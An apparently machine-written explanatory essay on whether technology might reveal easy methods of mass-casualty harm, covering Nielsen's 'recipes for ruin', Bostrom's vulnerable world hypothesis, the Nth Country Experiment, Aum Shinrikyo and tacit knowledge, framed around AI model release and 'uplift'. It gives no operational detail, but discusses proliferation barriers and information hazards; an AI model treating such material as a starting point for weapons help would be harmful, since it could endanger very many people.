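# Simple Recipes for Mass-Casualty Harm: Whether Technology Will Reveal Them, and What That Means for Releasing AI Models

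## What would count as a simple recipe for mass harm?

A simple recipe for mass harm is a method of killing very large numbers of people that one person or a small group could follow with ordinary skill and easily obtained means. The deadliest existing weapons do not fit that description, since building a nuclear weapon has so far taken the resources of a state. Some philosophers, scientists and heads of AI companies worry that further research might uncover a far easier method, and that artificial intelligence might speed up the search or help an unskilled person carry out the work. AI companies now consider that possibility when they decide which models to release, and to whom.

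The worry is older than the present AI models, and most of its vocabulary comes from people who were thinking about technology in general.

### The technology tree and recipes for ruin

Writers on the subject often picture invention as a technology tree, a term from strategy games in which a player must research one invention before the next becomes available. Real inventions depend on each other in much the same way. Electric light, for example, wasn't possible until people could generate a current. A society knows what it has already invented and can guess at the next few inventions. Beyond those, there might be one that is both enormously destructive and easy to copy, and people could discover it while looking for something else.

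Michael Nielsen, a physicist at the Astera Institute and co-author of the standard textbook on quantum computing, calls such an invention a recipe for ruin. He came to the idea by asking, in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), whether there might be a "trivially easy-to-follow recipe" for ending humanity that people are too stupid to find but a superintelligent machine could find for them. Two months later, in *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests* (2023), he reduced the idea to two conditions, that the technology is trivial to make and that it threatens civilisation.

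Nielsen (2024) gave his fullest definition the following year, in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* He describes a cheap and simple recipe that would let one person or a few people, with an ordinary education and only "typical resources", do catastrophic damage to humanity. He adds that nobody today knows of one. The definition excludes the leader of a nuclear power, who can already wreck civilisation but has far more than typical resources. It also excludes a runaway superintelligence that needed vast and costly machinery, but would include one that anybody could run on modest hardware. Nielsen takes his clean example from fiction. Ice-nine, in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, is a form of water that is solid at room temperature and freezes any ordinary water it touches, though as far as anyone knows it cannot exist.

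Nielsen points out that whether a technology is a recipe for ruin depends on the world around it as well as on the technology itself, which the word "recipe" tends to hide. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do little harm to another that has immunity. Long-range missiles pose a different sort of threat to a country that built a working missile shield first. The order in which technologies are developed therefore matters, and a method could stop being a recipe for ruin once the right defence exists. The line between ruinous technologies and merely dangerous ones is also not sharp. A method that let almost anyone kill fifty thousand people would be a simple recipe in the sense above, but it would not come close to ruining civilisation.

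*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) is the best-known earlier version of this worry. Its author, Bill Joy, was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, and it appeared in the magazine *Wired*. In the twentieth century, Joy wrote, nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and closely guarded information. Biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to be large, and governments had done most of the work in their own laboratories. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to be different in the twenty-first century. Companies were developing them for profit, and misusing them would take neither large facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he called the prospect "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He worried most that the products of these fields might copy themselves, whereas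 a bomb goes off only once. He thought destructive power would then pass from nation-states to "extreme individuals".

Joy thought that machines able to assemble objects molecule by molecule were quite likely within twenty years, but they did not arrive in that time. His general point about who holds destructive power does not depend on nanotechnology, though, and people now raise it about AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, quotes Joy's essay at length in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He takes Joy to mean that a massacre on the largest scale requires both motive and ability, and that the world has been fairly safe from lone killers because so few people have the ability. Amodei fears that an AI model able to walk a novice through expert work would remove that protection.

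### Easy nukes and the vulnerable world hypothesis

Unlike Joy and Nielsen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, says exactly how bad things would have to get. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom attributes the lack of a black ball so far to luck, not prudence.

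He illustrates the idea with an imagined history. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out for a walk. A bomb built on that idea needs material that is extremely difficult and expensive to produce. In the imagined version, a few common household objects would have been enough.

Szilard sees at once that he must keep the discovery secret, but he can't. If he asks other physicists to stop publishing without giving a reason, few will listen, and if he gives the reason, he reveals the secret. Even if he and Albert Einstein persuade President Roosevelt, and the United States bans nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories, the secret still spreads. University departments close, and some of the physicists who lost their posts work out what the secret is. Some of them tell a colleague to show that they are in the know, and scientists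 abroad make the discovery independently. The government could try to confiscate the household objects, but they are everywhere. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, attackers destroy many cities, and states regain control only through paid informants, constant monitoring, police raids on private homes and execution on the spot for possession. In the pessimistic version, law and order collapse, and the fighting stops only when nobody is left who can build a bomb. Even then, survivors would remember the idea or later physicists would rediscover it. Bostrom concludes that we were lucky nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

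The story makes it plausible that if mass destruction ever became that easy, secrecy, bans and ordinary policing would probably fail to contain it. Because the history is invented, it is not evidence that such a weapon is possible.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises this. Bostrom's wording is that if technological development continues, a set of capabilities will at some point arrive that makes "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". By that last phrase he means a world order with three features:

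1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly object to the act.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no dependable way of solving coordination problems between states or protecting what they hold in common, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
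3. Diverse motivations. There are a great many actors with the usual human spread of motives. Many of them pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

He also defines devastation numerically, as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting more than a decade. Today, 15 per cent of the population is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of the population at the time, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. The Great Depression also fell far short of the economic threshold, since it cut world output by about 15 per cent at most, and economies regained most of that loss in a few years.

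Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation is not necessarily doomed, because the prediction applies only to a world that keeps the three features. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls a rough converse the "friendly world hypothesis". It holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if institutions stay as they are.

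### How easy, and how destructive

Simple recipes belong to the "easy nukes" kind of vulnerability in Bostrom's scheme, where the danger is that destructive ability spreads to too many people. The scheme also covers technologies that tempt powerful states to strike first, activities in which millions of slightly harmful acts add up to a disaster, and experiments with a hidden risk of accidental catastrophe.

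How easy is too easy depends on how much damage each use does. Bostrom shows this with three imaginary cases.

| Case | What it takes | What one success yields | Does it make the world vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy nukes | Anyone at all, in an afternoon at home | A portable thermonuclear weapon | Definitely |
| Moderately easy nukes | Five semi-skilled people, working for a year | One bulky bomb with a yield of a few kilotons | Perhaps not quite |
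| Moderately easy bio-doom | Five semi-skilled people, working for a year | A biological agent that kills billions from a single release | Yes |

The team and the year of work are the same in the last two cases, and only the damage differs. With moderately easy nukes, Bostrom thinks, the great majority of cities might well escape, although a well-funded terrorist organisation would become a much greater threat than it is now. With moderately easy bio-doom a single group has to succeed once, and he expects that civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. A world is therefore vulnerable in this way if moderate harm is extremely easy to cause, or if extreme harm is moderately easy to cause. (Moderate, on this scale, means the loss of a city.)

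In the very easy case, no single attacker could devastate civilisation, because building hundreds of bombs and getting them into hundreds of cities would still be very hard. But hundreds of people acting independently could do it if each destroyed one city for their own reasons. This conclusion assumes that enough people would want to, which Bostrom argues is plausible without trying to measure it.

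### Mass casualties and the end of civilisation

Moderately easy nukes may fall short of Bostrom's threshold, but they would still let five people kill tens of thousands, which most governments would call intolerable. A mass-casualty event like this is much less severe than the devastation of civilisation, which is in turn much less severe than an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Bostrom reserves existential catastrophe for a separate version of his hypothesis.

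Much of the literature shifts between these levels, sometimes within one author's work. Nielsen's notes of December 2023 describe recipes for ruin that could "end humanity, or at least" do world-changing damage, while his 2024 essay describes recipes that could do "catastrophic damage to humanity". *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes them as very simple technologies "that would end humanity", and credits that possibility to Bostrom, whose main hypothesis requires far less destruction. Amodei mostly has in mind attacks with casualties "potentially in the millions or more", but in the same discussion he turns to a much more speculative danger that might, at worst, end all life on Earth.

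An attack that killed a million people would be among the worst crimes in history, but it would take more than 1,200 of them to reach Bostrom's 15 per cent. The levels are so far apart that evidence about one does not carry over to another. If an experiment showed that an AI model made a known kind of attack more likely to succeed, the model's developer would have good reason to act, but the result would not show whether a recipe could bring down civilisation. Likewise, a convincing argument that no weapon could kill everyone would do little to rule out an attack that killed millions.

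The right threshold depends on the decision it informs. Bostrom set his high because he was asking what could justify worldwide surveillance or something close to a world government, and only a very great harm could. Holding back one AI model, or restricting who may use it, is far less drastic, so it seems reasonable for a smaller danger to justify it.

Nielsen now thinks it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is than to treat the matter as true or false. In 1900, he writes, the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not have driven humanity extinct. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He believes that bioengineering has since put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors, using far fewer resources.

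### Four separate questions

People who argue about simple recipes are often answering different questions: whether such a recipe exists, whether anyone will find it, whether ordinary people could follow it, and whether releasing an AI model changes any of this. A yes to one doesn't guarantee a yes to the others, since a recipe could exist without anyone ever finding it. In the easy-nukes story, the answer to each of the first three is yes by assumption, which is part of what makes the story so alarming.

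Whether a recipe exists depends partly on what nature allows and partly, for the reasons Nielsen gives, on which defences people already have. The question is awkward to debate in public because, as Nielsen remarks, critics can dismiss a discussion as vague if it leaves out the details and as irresponsible if it includes them. When he published the text of his 2026 talk, he cut a section on particular pandemic agents, even though everything in it was public knowledge.

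A recipe that nobody discovers does no harm. Nielsen thinks people will never invent most possible technologies, because the number of possible designs grows exponentially further up the technology tree. What they do find depends heavily on where they look and what tools they use, including AI. Looking only in safe places is difficult because so much basic science is dual-use, meaning it can both benefit people and harm them. Quantum mechanics helped produce the transistor, a good deal of modern medicine, and the hydrogen bomb.

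Discovering a method does not mean everyone can use it. Physicists had a working atomic bomb by 1945, yet when Bostrom wrote, more than seventy years later, only nine states had nuclear weapons and no other group was thought ever to have had one. Scarce materials explain much of that. Skill can also be an obstacle, including tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and written instructions do not fully convey. Joy overlooks this when he writes of "knowledge alone". The difficulty of laboratory work is a good reply to Joy, but it does not show whether an easier method remains to be found.

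Releasing a model cannot change which methods are physically possible, but it could help people discover a method, carry one out, or build defences. Researchers call the help in carrying out a method "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find gives no uplift. Amodei argues that search engines never supplied certain key steps or much of the practical know-how, and that models can make a difference there. Uplift also depends on a model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving dangerous help. These include training it to refuse and adding classifiers, which are separate systems that screen requests and answers. Safeguards may reduce a model's uplift from a great deal to very little.

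## Is there reason to think such recipes exist?

Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin, so any argument that one exists must be indirect. People argue from how invention works, from experts' past misjudgements of what nature allows, and from civilisation's survival so far. Bostrom's urn is the best known of these arguments, and it is easy to think it proves more than he claims.

### The urn

In Bostrom's urn metaphor, people learn a ball's colour only after drawing it, when they can't put it back. Bostrom writes that if the urn contains a black ball and research continues, we will eventually draw it. The claim that the urn contains a black ball is the vulnerable world hypothesis itself, so the metaphor can't be evidence for it. The metaphor is mainly useful for seeing how little would protect us if the hypothesis were true.

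Bostrom has some grounds for attributing our survival so far to luck, because hardly anyone has been checking for dangerous discoveries. He describes researchers as trying to make every discovery as quickly as possible and share it with the whole world, without considering whether it might be catastrophic. Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that luck is notoriously hard to prove. Even if careful policy didn't protect us, luck isn't the only other explanation, since there may have been no catastrophic discoveries within reach.

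The historical record is better evidence about disasters that leave survivors than about extinction. If an invention had killed 15 per cent of the world's population, which is Bostrom's threshold, the survivors would have recorded it. No such record exists, which is evidence that black balls of that size are rare among the inventions made so far. Extinction would leave nobody to record it, so any civilisation able to ask about the risk has survived so far, however large the risk was. Its survival is therefore much weaker evidence that the risk is low.

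The urn also makes disaster look more inevitable than Bostrom says it is. If every draw carries the same chance of a black ball, a long enough series of draws is almost certain to produce one. Suppose, for illustration, that each new invention has a one in ten thousand chance of being a black ball. Civilisation then has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through ten thousand inventions, and less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through fifty thousand. If the chance instead starts at the same level but halves after every thousand inventions, the probability of never drawing a black ball is about 82 per cent, however long research goes on.

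Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. The chance might fall over time, because some inventions are defences that make later ones less dangerous. It might also rise, as science gives people control over more powerful processes. And if Nielsen is right that most possible technologies will never be invented, such a recipe could exist without anyone ever finding it.

Bostrom himself says the simple urn is inadequate once people choose which technologies to pursue. He suggests giving the balls textures that correlate with their colours, so that people can feel some warning before drawing one. He would also tie some balls together, so that drawing one pulls out others, and replace the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors reaching in at once. These changes make the picture more realistic, but they don't all affect the risk in the same way. Texture gives people a chance to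 avoid a black ball, while the strings mean that a harmless-looking discovery may bring a dangerous one with it.

### What experts failed to foresee

The next argument starts from our ignorance of what technology will make possible. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, often considered the father of nuclear physics, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard read about the speech in his newspaper, went for a walk because it annoyed him, and thought of the chain reaction on that walk. Near the end of the Second World War, Admiral William Leahy, the most senior officer in the US armed forces, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he spoke as an expert in explosives.

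Nielsen tells the Leahy story to show that a well-informed person can find a real danger absurd. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy and had long experience of naval weapons. Nielsen argues that without the new physics, there was no reason to expect that two inert lumps of material could destroy a city if brought together very quickly. The possibility had always existed, but almost nobody had suspected it a few decades earlier.

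Leahy is not the best example, though, because his expertise was in conventional explosives, and by 1945 the physicists on the project knew far more about the bomb than he did. Rutherford was an expert in the right subject, but his mistake was about whether people could usefully release the energy at all. They could, but only with great difficulty. A recipe for ruin has to be both enormously destructive and easy to follow, and the atomic bomb meets only the first condition. These stories are also a somewhat biased sample, since people remember the experts who declared something impossible shortly before somebody did it, and forget the ones who said the same and were right.

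Specialists can also go wrong in their own field. In 1954 American scientists calculated that Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear test in the Pacific, would yield about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had misjudged one of the reactions. Some years earlier, physicists had considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They correctly concluded that it would not. But in their written report, completed a year after the first bomb test, they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Bostrom thinks we may be lucky that the scientists' mistake was about the yield and not the atmosphere.

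The atmosphere calculation is at least partly reassuring, since it shows that experts can sometimes rule out a particular catastrophe before anyone risks it. But they can only rule out dangers that somebody has thought of.

Nielsen also argues that the energy in a nuclear explosion would not be expensive to buy, which removes one reason for thinking that easy nukes are impossible. A one-kilotonne explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is almost 4 million joules and costs roughly 5 cents wholesale, so the same amount of energy would cost something like $50,000 as electricity. The cost of energy therefore can't be what makes nuclear weapons expensive. This calculation doesn't show that there is an easier way to release nuclear energy, and as far as anyone knows there isn't one.

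His most useful example is an imaginary planet. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which puts out fires, and much of its surface is covered in sand made of magnesium instead of silica. A very thin coating of magnesium oxide keeps each grain stable. The inhabitants have never seen a fire and have no reason to think one could happen. But someone who made a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the grains through their coating. Magnesium burns hot enough to break down the surrounding carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so the fire would sustain itself and spread wherever there was sand.

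A recipe for ruin exists on this planet, and it would be trivial to carry out. The idea would seem ridiculous to anyone who didn't know the chemistry, and the inhabitants are protected mainly by their ignorance of it. Nielsen asks whether there might be similar recipes on Earth that we simply don't know about.

Nielsen's planet doesn't show whether Earth has such a recipe, because he chose the ingredients so that catastrophe would follow, just as Bostrom did with his household objects. He also says that he has made only a few basic checks of the chemistry and has not done the detailed calculations. If the chemistry holds up, the example shows that known physical law permits a world with a recipe for ruin whose inhabitants have no idea of it. That would refute the claims that such recipes are impossible in principle or that we would surely have noticed one. Estimating the probability for Earth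 would require knowing how many possible technologies hide something similar, and nobody has any way of counting them.

### Would it not have happened already?

One common-sense reply is that if mass destruction were so easy, it would have happened by now. Nielsen first heard this argument as a graduate student, applied to ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches. Water has been moving, freezing and thawing on Earth for billions of years. If its molecules could easily fall into such an arrangement, they would have done so by chance, the oceans would be solid, and we would not exist.

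Nielsen thinks this is reasonable up to a point, but that it fails because searching by chance is so slow. Even a modest number of parts can be arranged in an enormous number of ways. A string of 200 units, each of which can be one of two kinds, has about 10<sup>60</sup> possible forms. If nature had tried a trillion trillion of them every second since the Earth formed, it would have covered less than a billionth of a billionth of the total.

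A person who understands the material does not have to search like that, because they can use what they know to move towards the forms that matter. Nielsen's general point is that people seldom discover new weapons by accident. They usually come to understand something better first, and then know where to look. Natural processes such as lightning and volcanic eruptions never produced an atomic bomb, but physicists built one less than twelve years after Szilard's walk.

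Our survival seems to tell us most about the simplest recipes. Nature has applied heat, impacts and sparks to common materials countless times, and people have mixed and heated whatever they could find for thousands of years, so we would probably have seen any recipe that took only a step or two of this kind. The argument is much weaker for a recipe that is simple to follow but hard to think of, because nobody could stumble on it without a lot of science first. Nielsen does not suggest that either easy nukes or ice-nine is likely. His reply removes a reason to be confident that no such recipes exist, but gives no reason to think that any do.

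There have also been directed searches, and nobody has announced a recipe for ruin. This is some evidence that none exists, but it is weaker than it would otherwise be because a government that found a weapon anyone could copy would have strong reason to keep it secret. Bostrom notes that a successful attempt to suppress a discovery may leave no public trace.

### Why physical law does not settle it

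Nielsen came to think that whether a recipe for ruin exists depends partly on accidents of history, such as which diseases people are already immune to. He had at first thought that physical law determined the answer, given a civilisation's existing technology.

Fire is a more familiar case. It is dangerous anywhere, but much less so in a city with fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and a building code. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, according to a figure Nielsen quotes. As he points out, people deal with fire mainly by making their surroundings less vulnerable to it, rather than by making matches safer.

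Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. In his easy-nukes story, the vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the method, and closes if people develop an affordable way to keep the explosions from doing unacceptable damage or if civilisation loses the ability to make the bombs. Otherwise, the world stays vulnerable permanently. The same invention can also be good for one society and ruinous for another. Bostrom suggests that the European inventions behind ocean travel and overseas conquest were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia.

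Whether such recipes exist depends on when you ask, and the answer can get worse over time as well as better. If immunity fades or people let their defences decay, an old method that was once manageable could become a recipe for ruin without anyone inventing anything.

### The case for a friendly world

Most people who work on technology take for granted the friendly world hypothesis, which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear. Nielsen says he implicitly believed it for most of his life. On this view, science is good on the whole, and governments should restrict only its plainly harmful applications. They might ban leaded petrol or asbestos, for instance, but not the basic chemistry that led to them.

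He worded the hypothesis so that it and Bostrom's could both be false. Bostrom's is that devastation is extremely likely under present institutions, and the other is that it is extremely unlikely, so neither would be true if the odds were even. People who argue as though they had to choose one of the two overlook the range in between, which may well be the most plausible.

A good deal of history supports the friendly view. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) describes what he calls the best sceptical response, that dangers and defences develop together. People allow innovation, watch for problems and deal with them as they appear, as they did with the ozone hole through the Montreal Protocol and, to some extent, with nuclear weapons through the non-proliferation treaty. Nielsen admits that this method has worked well. For each failure, such as asbestos or leaded petrol, he thinks there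 are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame.

He answers that the method works only if new dangers arrive slowly enough for institutions to respond. Sometimes they don't, and he again cites Leahy as an expert whom a sudden change caught unprepared. A simple weapon may also be very hard to defend against, as nuclear weapons are, because nothing in nature guarantees that attack and defence will be equally difficult. This is a sound objection to relying on past success, but it applies only if a sudden and very destructive discovery is waiting to be made, which is the point in dispute.

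Nielsen complains that many enthusiasts for technology treat the friendly world as obvious and refuse to discuss it. He may be right about them, but their position could still be true. He also admits that people on both sides rely on intuitions from their own training. Physicists, chemists and biologists who know the history of their subjects have seen simple rules produce things nobody expected, from superfluidity to nuclear chain reactions, so they are more likely than economists to expect further surprises. Nielsen wrote in 2026 that he finds it "very likely" that a superintelligent AI would discover recipes for ruin. He gives no calculation, so it is probably best read as a thoughtful physicist's judgement.

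Many people in the technology world say it is getting easier for individuals and small groups to do large amounts of damage. The economist Robin Hanson doubts this in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post about an early version of Bostrom's paper. He had yet to see anyone produce a data series showing such a trend for any of the harms they mention. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage small actors do and had not found one.

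If Hanson is right, people who worry about simple recipes lose what would have been their best direct evidence. But the lack of a trend is only weak evidence that such recipes don't exist, because Bostrom's worry is about a single discovery that changes everything, and that could happen without any earlier trend. Similarly, the growth of conventional bombs before 1945 would have been a poor guide to the size of the explosion at Hiroshima.

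Hanson's other objections are about what follows from the hypothesis, not whether a recipe exists. Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of much stronger policing and global governance, partly on the grounds that they are already well known. Hanson replies that anyone searching for new and unfamiliar benefits of governance should search just as hard for new and unfamiliar harms. He borrows the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law". It may be very hard to weigh an unlikely catastrophe that stronger government would prevent against an unlikely one that it would cause. Hanson would prefer to make governments more competent first, so that people get the benefits with fewer of the harms. Someone could accept a real chance of a black ball and still reject worldwide surveillance as the remedy for these reasons.

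A different sort of doubt comes from people who think that Bostrom is looking for danger in too narrow a place. David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), argues that civilisation might collapse without ever drawing a black ball, because the white and grey ones add up. Each technology depends on others, and a system that needs all its parts is more likely to fail than any one of them. If the parts fail independently, and part *i* fails with probability *F<sub>i</sub>*, the chance that the whole system fails is

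1 − (1 − *F*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *F*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *F<sub>N</sub>*).

If a system fails whenever any of its parts fails, and each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the system's chance of failing is nearly 10 per cent with ten parts and about 63 per cent with a hundred. Manheim contrasts an old family farm, which needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, with a modern one that relies on satellites, computer chips and distant servers. He also describes how carmakers discovered in 2011 that their suppliers of metallic paint all got a pigment from the same factory, which the tsunami in Japan had shut down.

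Real systems often have backups, and Manheim says that engineers designed computer networks to avoid this kind of fragility. He thinks failures could bring down civilisation only if complex systems were impossible to replace with simpler ones. Failures would also have to be rare enough for people to keep building far past the safe point, and then spread from one system to another or strike many at once. His hypothesis also depends on assumptions about the future, including that new technology will keep trading resilience for efficiency in at least one critical area, such as farming or transport. He says that a false assumption would refute it.

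Manheim regards the fragility and destructive-invention hypotheses as compatible and leaves open which is more likely. His argument matters here mostly because proving that the urn holds no black ball would not show that civilisation is safe. Also, if societies become more fragile, smaller attacks could do more damage, and a method that falls well short of causing ruin today might not always fall so far short.

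### Why a search for proof is dangerous

Nielsen doubts that people can resolve this disagreement by running a test, as they would try to do in most sciences. The vulnerable world hypothesis is about all possible future technologies, and people will only ever explore a tiny fraction of them. A search that found no recipe for ruin could have missed one, so it would not prove the friendly view. Finding one would be decisive evidence against that view, but the discovery itself would be terrible. Even that would not quite prove Bostrom's hypothesis, because one discovery would not show that devastation had been close to inevitable.

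Some people will want to look for such recipes anyway. Nielsen admits that he feels the pull himself, and that proving such a recipe possible is an immensely interesting scientific puzzle. He quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who spoke of the "glitter" of nuclear weapons and the illusion of limitless power they give scientists. Nielsen nevertheless writes that "we ought to resist" this attraction.

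Even without a published method, learning that something is possible can be a large part of the work of finding it. Nielsen tells of a leading American weapons designer who said in an interview that there was a very simple way to make a nuclear bomb, but refused to describe it. After the remark appeared in a book, at least two people set out to produce plausible designs. As far as Nielsen knows, the scarcity of the necessary material has prevented anyone from using them. Bostrom calls a risk that comes from spreading true information an information hazard, and he notes that even work meant to assess a risk can increase it this way. Trying to suppress a finding can also backfire. Bostrom thinks that an open argument about whether to publish some virus research may have drawn more attention to the results than ordinary publication would have.

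Ćirković takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks people should look into the urn on purpose, find the black balls and leave them there. He proposes a map of the technology tree, including branches nobody has reached yet, so that governments could see which lines of research lead to dangerous technologies. He says a good car mechanic doesn't need to know every part of a car, only how the main groups of parts fit together and which tend to fail. He accepts that mapping the tree would be very complex, but he gives examples of other things experts wrongly declared impossible and puts the burden of proof on anyone who says it can't be done.

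A rough map might well be useful, and if it showed only that a broad area of research deserved caution, an attacker would learn little from it. But a map detailed enough to identify a particular black ball would also help people find it, and a more accurate map could do more harm if it leaked. Its makers would have to be sure of keeping it secret, and Bostrom's story about Szilard gives little reason to expect that they could.

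Nielsen thinks that knowledge can make the hypothesis more or less plausible, even if no experiment can settle it. The history of existing weapons provides some of this knowledge, and people can study it without inventing anything new.

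## Have the most destructive weapons become easier to make?

Nuclear weapons are much easier to understand than in 1945, but still very hard to build. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group or other private organisation has ever had a nuclear weapon. Politics explains part of this, since many countries that could probably build a bomb have chosen not to, but it doesn't explain why groups that badly wanted one have failed to get it.

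### Secrecy and scarce material

An American experiment in the 1960s suggested that secrecy was not the main obstacle to making nuclear weapons. After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country", meaning any state that might come next. In 1964 Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design one from published sources alone. A third joined the following year, and one of the original pair later left. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records of this Nth Country Experiment, the supervising committee communicated with the physicists only in writing, so that facial expressions couldn't give anything away.

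The physicists worked part-time and finished in about three years. Nobody built the weapon, but the laboratory considered their design credible, and one of the physicists later recalled hearing that it would have been about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

These physicists were unusually skilled. An official asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, and James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who compiled the project's records, thought not. The laboratory chose its staff strictly, and Frank put these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They could also use the laboratory's computers. They had no access to secrets, but unlike the famous scientists who built the first bomb, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published research.

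They could not get fissile material, the rare material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, from a library. The project's records include a cost estimate for the imaginary country, in which producing this material was the largest expense. The plants would cost about $60 million to build (roughly $600 million in today's money) and about $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. The National Security Archive still regards access to fissile material as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

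This barrier has lasted because material does not spread the way knowledge does. Once a fact about physics is published, a million people can easily learn it, but every kilogram of fissile material has to be produced in an industrial plant. These plants are expensive and hard to hide, and governments guard the material they produce. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought a lot of foreign equipment but still did not produce enough material for one bomb. A non-state group would have to steal or buy the material. In the 1990s, the wealthy Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo reportedly sent a senior member to Russia eight times in one year with $15 million to spend on a bomb, and he came back without one.

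That doesn't make it impossible for terrorists to build a nuclear weapon. Robert Selden, one of the three physicists, said after the September 2001 attacks that a group could do it if it was technically very capable and had a lot of resources. Even in his view, nuclear weapons are far from a simple recipe.

### What Aum Shinrikyo achieved

Chemical and biological weapons do not need fissile material, so people have often assumed that terrorists could make them fairly easily. Aum Shinrikyo is the main test of that assumption. At its peak the cult had 20,000 to 40,000 members worldwide, and teaching material from the University of Pittsburgh puts its wealth in March 1995 at about $1.5 billion. It was good at recruiting scientists and engineers, though most were young and inexperienced.

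The cult tried and failed to make biological weapons, but it did make a chemical one, a nerve agent, which members released on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack injured more than 6,000 people and killed 13, far fewer than the cult wanted to kill.

*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) concludes that mass-casualty bioterrorism is considerably harder than many people had claimed. Aum had money, dedicated staff and strong motivation, but could not produce a biological weapon capable of killing on a large scale. A lone attacker with ordinary means would presumably have had even less chance at the time.

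Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, drew a less comforting lesson from a long study of the cult that he led and the Washington think tank CNAS published in 2011. Fox News reported that Danzig and his colleagues described Aum's efforts as often bumbling but thought its persistence was the key to its success with the nerve agent. Terrorists need time for trial and error, and Aum had years. Bleek also found, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, that repeated failure did not deter the cult.

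These conclusions are compatible. Rosenau mostly explains why the biological programme failed, and Danzig explains how a clumsy organisation still got a chemical weapon. Together they suggest that the work was hard, but that a determined group could do some of it if nobody stopped them first. One cult is too little evidence to conclude much more. Aum's leaders may simply have managed their scientists badly, in which case a better-run group might have got further with less money.

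Bleek describes Aum's biological weapons programme as the most extensive ever discovered outside a government, and as one of only two known attempts of its kind. The other was a series of letters posted to American politicians and journalists in 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory, although some experts have questioned the scientific evidence. If the FBI was right, the successful attacker already had the professional skills that Aum, a large organisation whose programme failed, was trying to acquire.

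### Skill that is hard to write down

Part of the difficulty seems to be the tacit knowledge that such work requires. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) draw on interviews with American weapons designers to argue that this knowledge is crucial to nuclear weapons. If the designers all retired without training successors, they argue, the world would in an important sense have uninvented the bomb, and anyone who wanted one would have to go through something like the original invention again.

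Mackenzie and Spinardi's best evidence, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, comes from countries that tried to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a detailed description of it. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, but they still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent the weapon. Much of that effort went into producing the material for the bomb, but Mackenzie and Spinardi say that the Soviet engineers also had to develop many of the practical skills themselves. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

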